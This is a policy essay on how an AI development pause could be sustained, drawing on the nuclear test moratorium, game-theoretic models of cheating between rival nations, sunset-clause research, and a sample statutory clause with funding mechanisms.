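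## Judging whether rivalry and stored-up computing power keep urgency alive

Whaling fleets shrank and reactor builders lost their skills while moratoria kept them idle. AI developers might instead become more capable of a dangerous advance during a pause, because unused chips and know-how would keep accumulating, and a rival government might secretly use them. On this argument, the rates of decay given above are too pessimistic for AI, because officials would know that the danger was growing every month.

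The possible overhang is large. If the stock of compute doubles every six months, it grows 16-fold in two years and about 1,000-fold in five. A training run that needed every available chip for 100 days at the start of a pause would take about six days two years later. Companies that couldn't train new models would probably buy fewer chips, so five years of growth at that rate is unlikely. But even at one doubling a year, the stock would be 32 times as large after five years.

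Idle chips would not alarm voters the way a startling new model does. The public did not stay alarmed throughout the Cold War either, and grew apathetic after the 1963 test-ban treaty. The argument that rivalry and stored-up computing power keep urgency alive therefore applies mainly to generals, ministers and intelligence officials, who would read reports on a rival's data centres even without press coverage.

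Such reports could make officials hurry to resume development, so that they are ready to train new models before the rival does. They could also make officials hurry to prepare for resumption by finishing alignment research, tests and verification tools before anyone restarts. A government that discovered a rival's hidden data centre might pay its own developers to keep their training teams together and call the money preparation, although it would do nothing for safety. Some work, especially building tools to detect secret training, would serve both purposes.

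### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The closest precedent is the halt in nuclear testing that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began in late 1958. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces it to worldwide fear of radioactive fallout and to a Soviet announcement in March 1958 that Moscow would stop testing on its own. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to police a ban, and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons.

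On 22 August, the day after the scientists finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other two countries did the same. All three hurried to complete more tests before negotiations on a permanent ban opened on 31 October. The American halt began the next day, and the last Soviet explosion followed on 3 November, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Operations Nougat and Whetstone*.

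The clear piece of preparation to complete during this moratorium was an inspection system, but the negotiators never agreed on one. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit the site of any suspicious tremor, while the Soviets wanted a veto over visits and local staff at most of the monitoring posts. New American data then seemed to show that the Geneva scientists had badly underestimated how hard it was to tell a test from an earthquake, though this later proved wrong. Some senior American officials would have accepted an imperfect system, but conservative Republicans in the Senate insisted on an ironclad one.

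In the spring of 1960, the two sides agreed on the outline of a test ban that exempted small underground tests. On 1 May, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and hopes of completing the deal at that month's Paris summit disappeared.

By then the moratorium depended on just two statements. The United States had ended its formal commitment in late December 1959, promising only to give notice before it tested again. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, replied on 3 January 1960 that his country would not test unless the West did, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. The halt lasted another 20 months.

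People on both sides kept pressing to resume testing. The Pentagon lobbied constantly for new tests, and opponents of a ban devised elaborate theories of how the Soviets could evade it. In November 1961, Time's *The Atom* reported that American laboratories had developed some 30 weapons since 1958 that they had not been able to test. These untested designs were a kind of overhang and gave scientists another reason to want the moratorium to end.

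The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. American intelligence analysts gave their explanation six days later in the Office of the Historian's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961). They believed that Soviet military leaders wanted tests for technical reasons, mainly to develop defences against missiles, and that Khrushchev also wanted to intimidate the West over Berlin. They thought he had probably decided in late July, but workers had been preparing the test sites for many months in case he did. They also believed Soviet leaders had expected the United States to resume first and take the blame.

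The Soviets could therefore go from a decision to a first explosion in about five weeks. They carried out a series of 50 tests, according to the Nevada National Security Site's *NTS 50th Anniversary Newsletter*. The United States answered on 15 September with the first of nine small underground tests in Nevada, where it already had a site. It did not test in the atmosphere again until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviets resumed testing. *Time* described the Americans as starting "almost from scratch", without even a good site for large explosions.

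American officials had meant to stay ready to resume full-scale testing. Maintaining that ability was one of the general duties of the military's weapons-effects test organization, according to notes in a document archive kept by ICAAD, a human-rights group. The same notes show that in the first half of 1960 the organization's test division lost 35% of its authorized staff, and the number of programme offices fell from nine to six. This happened while the Soviet rivalry was at its height and the Pentagon was demanding new tests.

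In March 1962, President Kennedy gave a reason for the lack of readiness in an address printed in the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962). He said a free society could not keep its best scientists working on an experiment that might never take place, or keep large laboratories on standby until another country broke an agreement. His government had studied the idea and found it "impossible of execution". Kennedy had some reason to exaggerate because he was justifying a return to atmospheric testing, but the staff cuts of 1960 support his claim.

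During an AI pause, this problem would mainly affect people with nothing to do until the restart, such as teams that train new models and evaluators who test them before release. Alignment researchers could go on experimenting with existing systems, so they would be easier to keep.

The moratorium seems to have postponed tests more than it prevented them. The three nuclear powers held 231 atmospheric tests from 1953 to 1958, or about 39 a year. After the Soviet resumption, the superpowers tested more than 200 weapons by the end of 1962. That averages more than 50 a year over the four years from 1959, including the moratorium. The comparison is rough because the later figure also includes underground tests, but the burst of testing resembles what people fear from an AI overhang.

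Kennedy concluded that the United States should never again offer a moratorium without inspection. Time reported in early 1962 that his government had also begun to demand inspections that would catch preparations for a test as well as the test itself. An AI agreement would need similar inspections, because a government could assemble the chips, data and staff for a large training run without breaking a rule that covered only the run.

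### How long an agreement between rivals could last

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how growing compute would affect a pause between two rivals. The model starts with a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their AI systems but continue safety research, while compute in each country doubles every six months. Quadrupling compute only doubles research speed, so research capacity doubles once a year.

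Suppose the follower secretly resumes development. It advances through its own research and by picking up methods from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Let G be the gap between the two countries, a the progress the follower makes each month by itself, and δ the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. If a and δ stay constant and the leader stands still, the follower catches up after T months:

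T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Diffusion is fast when the gap is wide and slows as the gap narrows, so the last part takes longest to close. In Gan's example, diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at first, and a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up.

A secret programme that begins later in the pause starts from the same gap but has more compute, so it catches up sooner. The leader then has less time to discover the cheating and respond. Gan calculates how much monitoring would still deter the follower:

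| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed | Would both countries pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | No |

The third column gives the rate at which inspectors would discover a secret programme. At 0.05 a month, for example, they would take 20 months on average.

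The last two columns depend on what each outcome is worth to a country. Gan assigns a value of 3.2 to successful cheating, 2.5 to a pause that both sides keep, and 1.0 to an open race. If the leader catches the follower in time, it restarts its own programme and the two are back in a race. Successful cheating gains the follower 0.7 over keeping the pause (3.2 − 2.5), but getting caught in time reduces its payoff from 3.2 to 1.0, a loss of 2.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or 32%. With monitoring at rate m and a response window of w months, that chance is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32% when m × w is 0.383.

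The burden of monitoring also can't exceed what each country gains from pausing. A pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, and Gan sets the burden at 27 times the monitoring rate, so neither country would agree to a rate above 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056. At that rate, monitoring deters cheating only if the follower needs at least 0.383 ÷ 0.056 months to catch up, which is 6.89 months using unrounded figures. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, the burden of monitoring strong enough to deter cheating would outweigh either country's gain from the agreement.

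Two changes would extend this limit beyond month 18.9. If both countries did the same amount of safety research and could verify it, the pause would be safer and therefore worth more to them, and the agreement would hold until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring, without the matched research, would extend the agreement to month 31.8. Doubling that cost would prevent the countries from agreeing on a pause at all. A two-month delay in restarting the leader's programme would bring the limit forward to month 10.9.

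Most of these inputs are assumptions. Gan chose the values of the outcomes and the cost of monitoring for illustration, took the six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time from judgments by the AI Futures Project, and assumed a 12-month response window for cheating by the leader. The results depend heavily on the follower's strength. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for any agreement at the assumed cost of monitoring.

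Gan also counts the follower passing the level at which the leader's AI is frozen as a strategic defeat. In the same example, the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses top human experts. If only that final milestone mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat.

These results are discouraging for a five-year pause, the length of the halt in Plan A. Gan assumed a three-year pause, and month 31.8 is only the point after which too little of it remains for cheating to succeed. With a five-year pause in the same equations, halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement going until about month 36. After four years, the follower could catch up in about two months, and deterrence would take six times as much monitoring as at the start. These dates are only a rough guide to Plan A, because it would halt development at a higher level of capability than Gan's example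 does.

The deadline exists because compute keeps growing. A pause that also froze each country's stock of chips would remove it, though at the economic cost described earlier. Without such a freeze, governments would need cheaper verification tools within about a year and a half, so developing them belongs among the earliest preparations.

Gan's model leaves out decay, because its governments pay for monitoring whenever it is worth the price. If monitoring instead started at 0.056, the most the two countries would accept, and halved every nine years, as the American hospital grants did, it would stop deterring the follower at about month 16. If it halved every three years, as public attention does by the slowest estimate, it would fail after about a year. An agreement between rivals needs more effort each year, so even a modest decline in funding is dangerous.

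### Whether the pause comes early or late

Stored-up compute does not always make a pause more dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a developer going through what the AI Futures Project calls the takeoff period, which begins with AI that can automate software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, also by the AI Futures Project's judgment. Three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months.

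A 12-month pause at the very start lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points, to about 70%, even if safety researchers learn nothing. The early system is not very dangerous, so holding it for a year adds little risk. When development restarts, the developer has four times the compute and spends less time at each of the more dangerous levels. A later pause means holding a more dangerous system, and a pause starting at month 12.8 or later raises the total risk if nobody learns anything during it.

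This result depends on Gan's assumption that advancing twice as fast is twice as dangerous per month, so a given amount of progress carries the same total danger at any speed. If doubling the speed more than doubles the monthly danger, for instance because testers miss warning signs, the overhang could make even an early pause harmful.

Most of the benefit of an early pause comes from the preparation. In another of Gan's examples, the pause starts at month 1.5 and the developer moves its training compute to safety research. The risk falls by 55 points to 20%, compared with a fall of about 5 points when preparation stalls. The productivity of that research is also an assumption, chosen to match another of the AI Futures Project's judgments.

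Relying on public alarm to start a pause is difficult because a frightening accident is more likely once systems are powerful, when a pause has less to offer. Governments would probably have to start an early pause out of fear of each other's progress, before most voters were worried. Rivalry may therefore matter more for starting a useful pause than for sustaining one.

### Whether self-interest could sustain a moratorium

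*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a country does better to race, whatever its rival does, only if governments think losing control of a superintelligence would be a limited disaster. Critics of a pause often assume that racing is always better. In the paper's model, two countries each choose to race or pause, and a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of what it builds. The outcome depends on the gap between the countries, the advantage of winning, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of a safe win.

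For two equally capable countries in a winner-take-all contest with little uncertainty, the paper's formulas give two thresholds. If a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good, both countries race. If it would be more than 8.9 times as bad, each pauses even if the other races. In between, each prefers to pause if it trusts the other to do the same, but races if it doesn't. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither country can be sure that it would win by racing.

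Roussel and colleagues also find that when one country is well ahead, it may pause because it expects to win anyway, while the country behind races because it sees its only chance to overtake.

In practice, leaders act on how bad they believe a catastrophe would be, and that belief can fade. Suppose the leaders of both countries think the harm would be twice the benefit of winning, and so keep to a pause. If several quiet years lower their estimate by a quarter, to 1.5 times the benefit, both would again prefer to race. The model can't show this because each country chooses only once. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that repeated decisions and elections could change the result, since a party trying to win the next election may put short-term gains ahead of the country's interest.

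They also argue that concern about losing control is rising, citing open letters, polls and the safety institutes governments began creating in 2023. Two of the seven co-authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Their account of steady progress leaves out governments' retreat from AI safety in 2025. Rivalry with China helped cause that retreat, so rivalry can reduce leaders' attention to the danger as well as increase it.

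### Rivalry as a substitute for public attention

The best evidence that rivalry keeps urgency alive comes from the years just after the test moratorium collapsed. Kennedy kept seeking a test ban largely because he feared that more countries would get nuclear weapons. He warned in March 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and he hoped a treaty would put pressure on China. Soviet leaders had similar fears about West Germany. Each superpower had a strategic reason to finish the treaty, apart from what the public wanted. But the Cuban missile crisis had also renewed public alarm, so rivalry wasn't the only source of urgency.

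Distrust also supported some research on verification. The notes in ICAAD's archive mention early work on Vela Uniform, an American programme for detecting underground explosions. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff made better monitoring one of their conditions for accepting the treaty. An AI pause would probably get similar help from intelligence agencies, which are used to watching a rival for years even when the public has little interest.

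But rivalry also prevented the most important preparation, which was arranging inspections. Khrushchev regarded foreign inspectors as spies, and later wrote that they would have discovered how weak his country was. The 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. Governments with secret AI programmes, or with weaknesses they wanted to hide, would have the same reason to keep inspectors out of their data centres.

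Rivalry also affects countries differently. According to Moore's *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, British archives show great reluctance to resume nuclear testing in 1961 and 1962, and no strong lobbying for it by the military or atomic scientists. Britain's partnership with the United States may have reduced the pressure on it. Smaller members of an AI agreement might likewise rely on the United States and China to stay vigilant.

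Rivalry would probably keep some funding for detecting cheating and planning a quick restart. It would do less for alignment research, since a government worried mainly about its rival would rather have a more capable system than a better-understood one. That might change if each country had to show the other its safety work for the pause to continue, because a government that neglected the work would then risk restarting the race.

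## Choosing how the pause ends: expiry, renewal or conditions

Because attention fades and rivalry supports only some of the work, the legal default may determine whether AI development restarts or stays prohibited. There are four main ways to write that default.

| Design | What happens if nobody acts | Failure it invites | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed end date | The pause ends | A restart with the work unfinished | Developers hire for the date while the safety tests run late |
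| Sunset clause with renewal | The pause ends | An early lapse, or routine renewal without review | Short extensions inside spending laws; brief, empty debates |
| Exit condition with no date | The pause continues | Permanence | Nobody is working on the condition, or supporters keep adding to it |
| Conditions with a final date | Depends on the wording | Disputes over whether anyone has met the conditions | Vacant posts, late reports and lawsuits |

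A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. The main difference from a fixed end date is that everyone knows from the start that the pause might continue. With a fixed date, developers order chips and hire staff for a known restart, and anyone who wants to extend the pause has to disappoint them.

An exit condition is a stated requirement for ending a pause. Meeting it can either end the pause automatically or allow officials to end it. The whaling moratorium had the second kind of condition, so when scientists finished the review due in 1990, governments could still decline to act on it. An automatic ending makes a permanent pause less likely, but it gives a lot of power to whoever certifies that the condition has been met.

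### How often a sunset forces a real review

Legislators often add a sunset clause to get a controversial law passed, promising to review it later. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) describes how little review sometimes follows. In 2006, only 13 British MPs attended the first debate on renewing a law that let ministers restrict terrorism suspects without a trial. A committee later spent 32 minutes on a five-year renewal of the law that replaced it. An independent reviewer already reported on the replacement law every year, so good information doesn't guarantee that legislators will use it.

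Molloy and colleagues also cite an international study by John Finn, who found that anti-terrorism laws very rarely expire. But most temporary laws in Israel did expire, according to *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017). The Israeli study covered temporary laws in general, and the difference may depend on who wants a law to continue. Police and intelligence agencies value their anti-terrorism powers and press for renewal. An AI pause would have fewer such defenders and much richer opponents. It could still be renewed out of habit for a while, as the yearly drilling ban was, but a lapse seems the greater danger.

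American states have applied sunset clauses to whole agencies. In 2024 and 2025, a Texas commission reviewed 13 state bodies that would close unless legislators acted. Legislators adopted a substantial share of the commission's recommendations, according to the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026). Thirty-six states had adopted such reviews by the early 1980s, but a 1990 survey found that 12 had stopped, citing the cost, heavy lobbying and how few agencies had closed.

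The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarizes a study of about 60 years of state data by Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt. They associate sunset laws with a 27% rise in output per person within ten years. That figure is hard to believe, and it shrinks considerably when they leave out poorly matched states. Their more useful finding is that the gains tapered off after about five years, perhaps because the first reviews dealt with the weakest agencies and the others learned how to survive them. If that is right, a short pause would do better with one demanding review than with a vote every year.

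A sunset clause may also help a pause become law. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) cites a study of 1,025 bills from the 2007–2009 Congress, in which 13% of bills with a time limit became law, compared with 5% of permanent ones. The two kinds of bill may have differed in other ways. In the paper's own experiment, 1,639 American adults read proposed laws on drug overdoses or public health insurance, with or without a sunset. The sunset did not raise support overall, though it made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws. It did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones, so if voters came to see a pause as a Democratic cause, an end date might win over few Republicans.

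### Who gains as the date approaches

Supporters of an expiring law need a majority to renew it, so opponents can end it just by delaying the vote. Underhill and Ayres cite the legal scholar Rebecca Kysar, who argues that legislators can use the approaching expiry to extract concessions from groups that depend on the law. Research for the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, describes sunset reviews as a bargaining tool that state legislatures use against the executive.

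A single senator can block the renewal of a law that both parties support. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share signs of a cyberattack with the government or each other. It expired at the end of September 2025, although a ten-year renewal had bipartisan support and a House committee had approved one unanimously. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the responsible Senate committee, blocked it, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) recounts. Paul wanted an unrelated amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

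Congress has since revived the law through short extensions in spending bills, but the law has lapsed twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). The latest extension runs to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). In November business groups began another campaign for a ten-year renewal, this time as part of the annual defence bill (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026).

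The damage so far seems modest. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share information about threats, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from joining, and that the dispute had distracted people from other cybersecurity policy. Letting an AI pause lapse would probably do more harm, because a developer could start a training run within days. Developers would also have a strong bargaining position in the months before the deadline, because they could offer to drop their opposition to renewal in return for a higher computing limit or a few exemptions.

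Frequent renewals give a pause more chances to lapse. Suppose a pause has a 90% chance of surviving each renewal. A ten-year pause renewed every year faces nine renewals and has a 39% chance of lasting the full term. If it is renewed every three years, it faces three, and the chance rises to 73%. These figures assume that renewals are independent of each other, which real ones aren't, but a designer who wants a long pause should still require few of them.

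### Freezing construction while a town plans

American local governments regularly use moratoriums to give themselves time to prepare. For example, a town stops issuing building permits while it rewrites its plan, so that developers can't rush to build what the new plan will prohibit.

California limits these freezes to two years. Under the state's current statute, reproduced on the legal reference site FindLaw, a council can impose one for 45 days if it finds a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare. It can then extend the freeze by ten and a half months, and again by a year. Each step takes a four-fifths vote, so on a council of five, two members can end the freeze by voting against an extension. The council can't impose another freeze afterwards on the same grounds.

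Ten days before each expiry, the council must publish a written report on what it has done about the original problem. The first report can come too early to reveal much. The City of Santa Ana froze some development on 16 April 2024. On 7 May, its *Ten-Day Report Describing Measures Taken to Alleviate the Condition* (2024) described staff as only beginning their analysis. The statute also sets no penalty for a report that shows no progress.

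Courts enforce the threat requirement. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, a California appeal court struck down a city's freeze on new charter schools in 2019 because many inquiries from people who wanted to open them were not a current and immediate threat. If an AI law included a similar test, a court could strike down a pause that Congress had enacted before any disaster. The drafters would have to refer to the risk from future systems instead of a current threat.

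A town in Washington State can impose a freeze for up to six months, or up to a year if it draws up a work plan for the studies it needs, according to FindLaw's *Washington Revised Code Title 36. Counties § 36.70A.390*. The town can renew the freeze for six months at a time after a public hearing and written findings, and the statute sets no limit on the number of renewals. MRSC's guide for local governments, *Development Regulations and Zoning*, lists recent examples. In 2026 Snoqualmie stopped new battery-storage facilities for a year and directed its staff to draft rules for them. Mountlake Terrace extended a similar freeze by up to six months.

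California's rule can force a town to reopen before its plan is ready, and Washington's lets a slow town continue for years. An AI pause could combine California's firm limit with Washington's requirement that anyone who wants more time show a plan for using it.

The best-known dispute over a long building freeze reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). In 1981 the agency that regulates land around Lake Tahoe stopped most building there because runoff was clouding the water. It meant to finish a new regional plan by August 1983 but missed that date, extended the freeze and adopted the plan in April 1984. The freeze lasted 32 months, and landowners demanded compensation.

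The Court ruled, by six votes to three, that a temporary freeze does not automatically entitle owners to compensation. Judges have to consider the circumstances, including how long the freeze lasts. *Land Use Moratoria* quotes the majority as saying that a freeze of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism". The Court accepted 32 months in this case because the trial court had found that the agency reasonably needed that long. AI developers might bring similar claims over idle data centres, and a government could answer them better if it had a work plan and a record of progress.

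The dissenting justices counted the halt on building as lasting nearly six years, according to the planning newsletter CP&DR. California had sued over the 1984 plan, and a court blocked building under it until the agency adopted a revised one in 1987. An AI pause might similarly continue for years if campaigners or developers sued over the finished safety tests, unless the law limited how long such cases could take.

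### Whether an early pause uses up political will

An end date also affects whether there could be a second pause. People who want to pause AI at some point disagree about whether an early pause would make a later one harder or easier.

People who would delay a pause tend to treat political will as limited. If the public will tolerate a pause of only a few months, they would rather have it when AI systems are most dangerous and most useful for safety research. They also worry that if a government paused AI and nothing bad happened, voters might decide that the warnings had been false, particularly if the pause had led to job losses or helped China catch up.

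Supporters of an early pause reply that governments can't stop an industry at the right moment, because nobody knows when that is. Negotiations and inspections also take years to arrange, and supporters say a first pause would get them in place. They add that it would show a pause is possible, which many people doubt and give as their reason for not supporting one. Others answer that a frightened government could order the largest laboratories to stop immediately and settle the details later. That might work within one country, but an agreement with China would take longer.

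Both sides cite Covid. Sceptics say that doing something once makes it easier to repeat only if people later think it was fair and effective, and that opponents of pandemic restrictions have had years to organize. The other side replies that lockdowns disrupted everyone's life, whereas most people would hardly notice a pause on training. Governments also learned during the pandemic how to develop and distribute vaccines quickly, so they can evidently get better at responding to a problem even as the public becomes less willing to go along.

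The governments that had observed the nuclear test moratorium still reached another agreement after it collapsed, signing a partial test ban two years later.

Whether an early pause makes a later one more likely probably depends on whether it produces anything. Suppose the chance of a later pause is 30% without an early one, 45% after an early pause that produces working safety tests, and 15% after one that people regard as wasted. The early pause then makes a later one more likely only if it has a better than even chance of producing those tests. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an early pause could build political will if it is productive or use it up if it is badly prepared.

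The backlash is hard to prevent, because an uneventful pause looks the same whether it averted a disaster or was never needed. Leaders could reduce the risk by announcing in advance that they will judge the pause by the work completed, and by ending it on time when the work is done.

Some people would rather set a condition for starting the pause. Governments would agree now that training must stop once a model passes a defined threshold of danger, such as the ability to copy itself and operate without help. Nobody would have to give up anything immediately, so the agreement might attract wider support, and the will to pause should be stronger once there is clear evidence of danger. But evaluators might not recognize the threshold until a developer had crossed it.

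### A sample clause for a three-year pause

The following draft for an American law relies on a schedule of safety tests and an independent reviewer whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms.

1. From 1 July 2027 to 30 June 2030, nobody may train an AI system with more than 10²⁴ FLOP of computation.
2. By 30 June each year, the reviewer shall publish a report on every test in the schedule. It shall state whether researchers have met the test, when they are likely to if they have not, and whether a narrower ban would now be enough.
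3. If the reviewer certifies that researchers have met every test, the ban ends 60 days later.
4. If the reviewer certifies by 31 March 2030 that a test remains unmet, and publishes a plan for meeting it with named staff and dates, the ban continues until 30 June 2031. The reviewer may extend it once more, in the same way, until 30 June 2032.
5. If the reviewer issues no certificate by 31 March 2030, the ban continues until 31 December 2030 and then ends.
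6. If the ban ends while a test remains unmet, each training run above the limit requires a licence. The licensing agency shall decide each application within 90 days and give its reasons.
7. A court shall decide any challenge to a certificate within 60 days.

The clause names calendar dates because Molloy and colleagues found that vague formulas leave people unsure when a law expires. It leaves extensions to the reviewer so that one committee chair can't block them. The two houses of Congress could not grant an extension by themselves, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such decisions must also go to the president. Congress could still change any date by passing a new law.

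This arrangement depends heavily on one official. A president who wanted the ban to end could appoint someone who would certify almost anything. Leaving the post empty would achieve less, because under paragraph 5 the ban would last six more months and licensing would follow. Licensing could itself become a permanent ban in practice if the agency refused every application.

**If preparation finishes early.** Suppose researchers meet the last test in March 2029 and the reviewer certifies the results on 15 April. The ban ends 60 days later, on 14 June, just over a year ahead of schedule. If the law set only a fixed end date, developers would have to wait until mid-2030. By then, if the stock of chips doubled every year, twice as much compute would be ready for the restart. If meeting the tests only allowed governments to end the ban, they might never do so. But because passing the tests ends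 the ban automatically, developers would lobby for easy ones. Anyone who thought the certificate was wrong would have the 60 days to persuade a court, or to persuade Congress and the president to change the law.

Suppose the pause lasts three years and the tests need three years of work at the full rate. If researchers' effort declines after the pause begins, the tests will not be ready when it ends. The share of the work they complete depends on how fast their effort declines.

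| Work completed by | Effort halves every three years | Effort halves every year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2030 | 72% | 42% |
| 30 June 2031 | 87% | 45% |
| 30 June 2032 | 99% | 47% |

In the slower decline, development would restart at a fixed end date with more than a quarter of the work undone. The two extensions allow almost all of it to be finished, and licensing covers the last few weeks. An exit condition with no date would have given nearly the same result, ending the ban in August 2032.

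In the faster decline, two more years of pause add only five percentage points, and an exit condition with no date would never be met. Paragraph 4 therefore requires a plan with named staff. If the reviewer found that most researchers had left and nobody would replace them, there would be no credible plan to publish, so the ban would end on 30 June 2030. Licensing would then begin with less than half the work done.

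## Protecting the money for preparation

Researchers can meet the tests in the sample clause only if someone pays them for three to five years. Governments usually protect such funding by ring-fencing it, which means an agency may by law spend it only on a named purpose. Congress can still take the money back, however, and a president can leave it unspent. Governments have four main ways to make the money last.

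| Method | How it works | Who can still cut it |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-year appropriation | Congress votes several years of money at once | Congress, by cancelling what remains; the president, by not spending it |
| Dedicated levy | A tax on the industry pays into a special fund | Congress, by letting the tax lapse or the fund sit idle; companies, by doing less of what the tax covers |
| Endowment | The government pays an independent body the whole sum at the start | Trustees, through bad investments or a change of purpose; Congress, if the body stays inside the government |
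| Treaty contributions | Member governments agree on a new total every few years | Any member, by paying late or not at all; all of them, by agreeing on a smaller total |

Multi-year funding is the easiest kind to arrange, but it may also be the easiest to lose. From the 1970s, Congress funded American public broadcasting two years ahead to keep politicians from punishing stations for their coverage. In July 2025, it cancelled $1.1 billion it had already approved for the next two years, and the corporation that distributed the money began to close within weeks.

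A president can do similar damage without a vote. According to the EFI Foundation (2026), the Energy Department had $80 billion available for science and energy innovation in 2025, some of it left over from earlier years, but committed only 2% of it and cancelled 345 projects. Congress responded with a clause forbidding the department to end an award because it no longer suits the department's priorities. The clause protects existing awards but doesn't make the department grant new ones. An AI pause law could therefore require the responsible agency to sign contracts covering the whole pause during the pause's first year.

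An endowment is harder for a government to take away. Britain endowed Nesta, a body that supports innovation, with lottery money in 1998. When a new government set out to close public bodies in 2010, Nesta became a charity and kept its endowment. At a return of 3% above inflation, about $738 million would pay for ten years of the $84 million a year that IFP thinks CAISI needs. The trustees would have to hold something like government bonds, because AI shares could lose much of their value in a pause, just when the work began.

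### The price of the 1963 test ban

The most successful protection of this kind came from a bargain over the nuclear test-ban treaty of 1963. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who lead the American armed forces, feared that the treaty would cause "euphoria" and that the country would let down its guard. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* describes the four "safeguards" they demanded in return for their support:

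1. An aggressive programme of underground tests, which the treaty allowed.
2. Modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists.
3. The facilities to resume tests in the atmosphere promptly.
4. Better monitoring of the treaty and of Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity.

The treaty needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. On 10 September President Kennedy wrote to the two party leaders with "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" that covered the safeguards. The letter helped win over Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, and two weeks later the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

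The money followed within weeks. *AEC Supplemental Authorizing Legislation, Fiscal Year 1964* (1963), the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's record of a closed hearing on 31 October, shows the operating budget for weapons rising 14%, from $688 million to $783 million. Officials covered the increase with savings on uranium and the previous year's unspent funds. They also asked for $17.9 million for 12 building projects, including a radiochemistry laboratory and a $255,000 cafeteria extension. Eleven of the 12 were in New Mexico and California, which both had members on the committee.

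Officials also set targets for resuming atmospheric tests. They wanted to be able to test a stockpiled weapon within two months of a decision, a new design within three, and the effects of an explosion on military equipment within six. In 1962 the United States had taken almost eight months to resume atmospheric testing.

In 1962, Kennedy had described the difficulty of keeping good scientists on standby. The safeguards largely avoided this problem because the scientists still had underground tests to work on. Funding for alignment research during an AI pause would likewise pay for current work as well as readiness.

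However, the safeguards funded a lot that an AI pause should not. They paid for new weapons and helped the arms race continue under the treaty. Only the fourth safeguard, on monitoring, closely resembles the preparation an AI pause is meant to allow.

The promise to stay ready to test in the atmosphere was also the first of the four to weaken. In January 1976 President Ford replaced the duty to resume "promptly" with a duty to maintain a "basic capability". Department of Defense records show that in their 15th status report, covering the 15 months to September 1976, the Joint Chiefs judged readiness adequate, presumably by the looser standard, but rated support for the laboratories and for underground tests only marginally adequate. In 1993 Congress banned spending on readiness for atmospheric tests. It had good reasons to do so, since underground tests had proved very useful and atmospheric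 ones would have been unpopular. But hardly anyone's career depended on that readiness, while the laboratories employed thousands of people.

### Thirty-four years without a test

In October 1992, with the Cold War over, President George H. W. Bush signed a spending law that stopped American nuclear tests for nine months. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since. The weapons laboratories had lost their main way of checking that old weapons still worked, and in 1993 Congress created the Stockpile Stewardship Program to preserve their scientists' skills. The scientists study how weapons age, run computer simulations, and X-ray mock-ups as they implode, while engineers replace worn parts. The program paid for some of the world's fastest computers and its largest laser.

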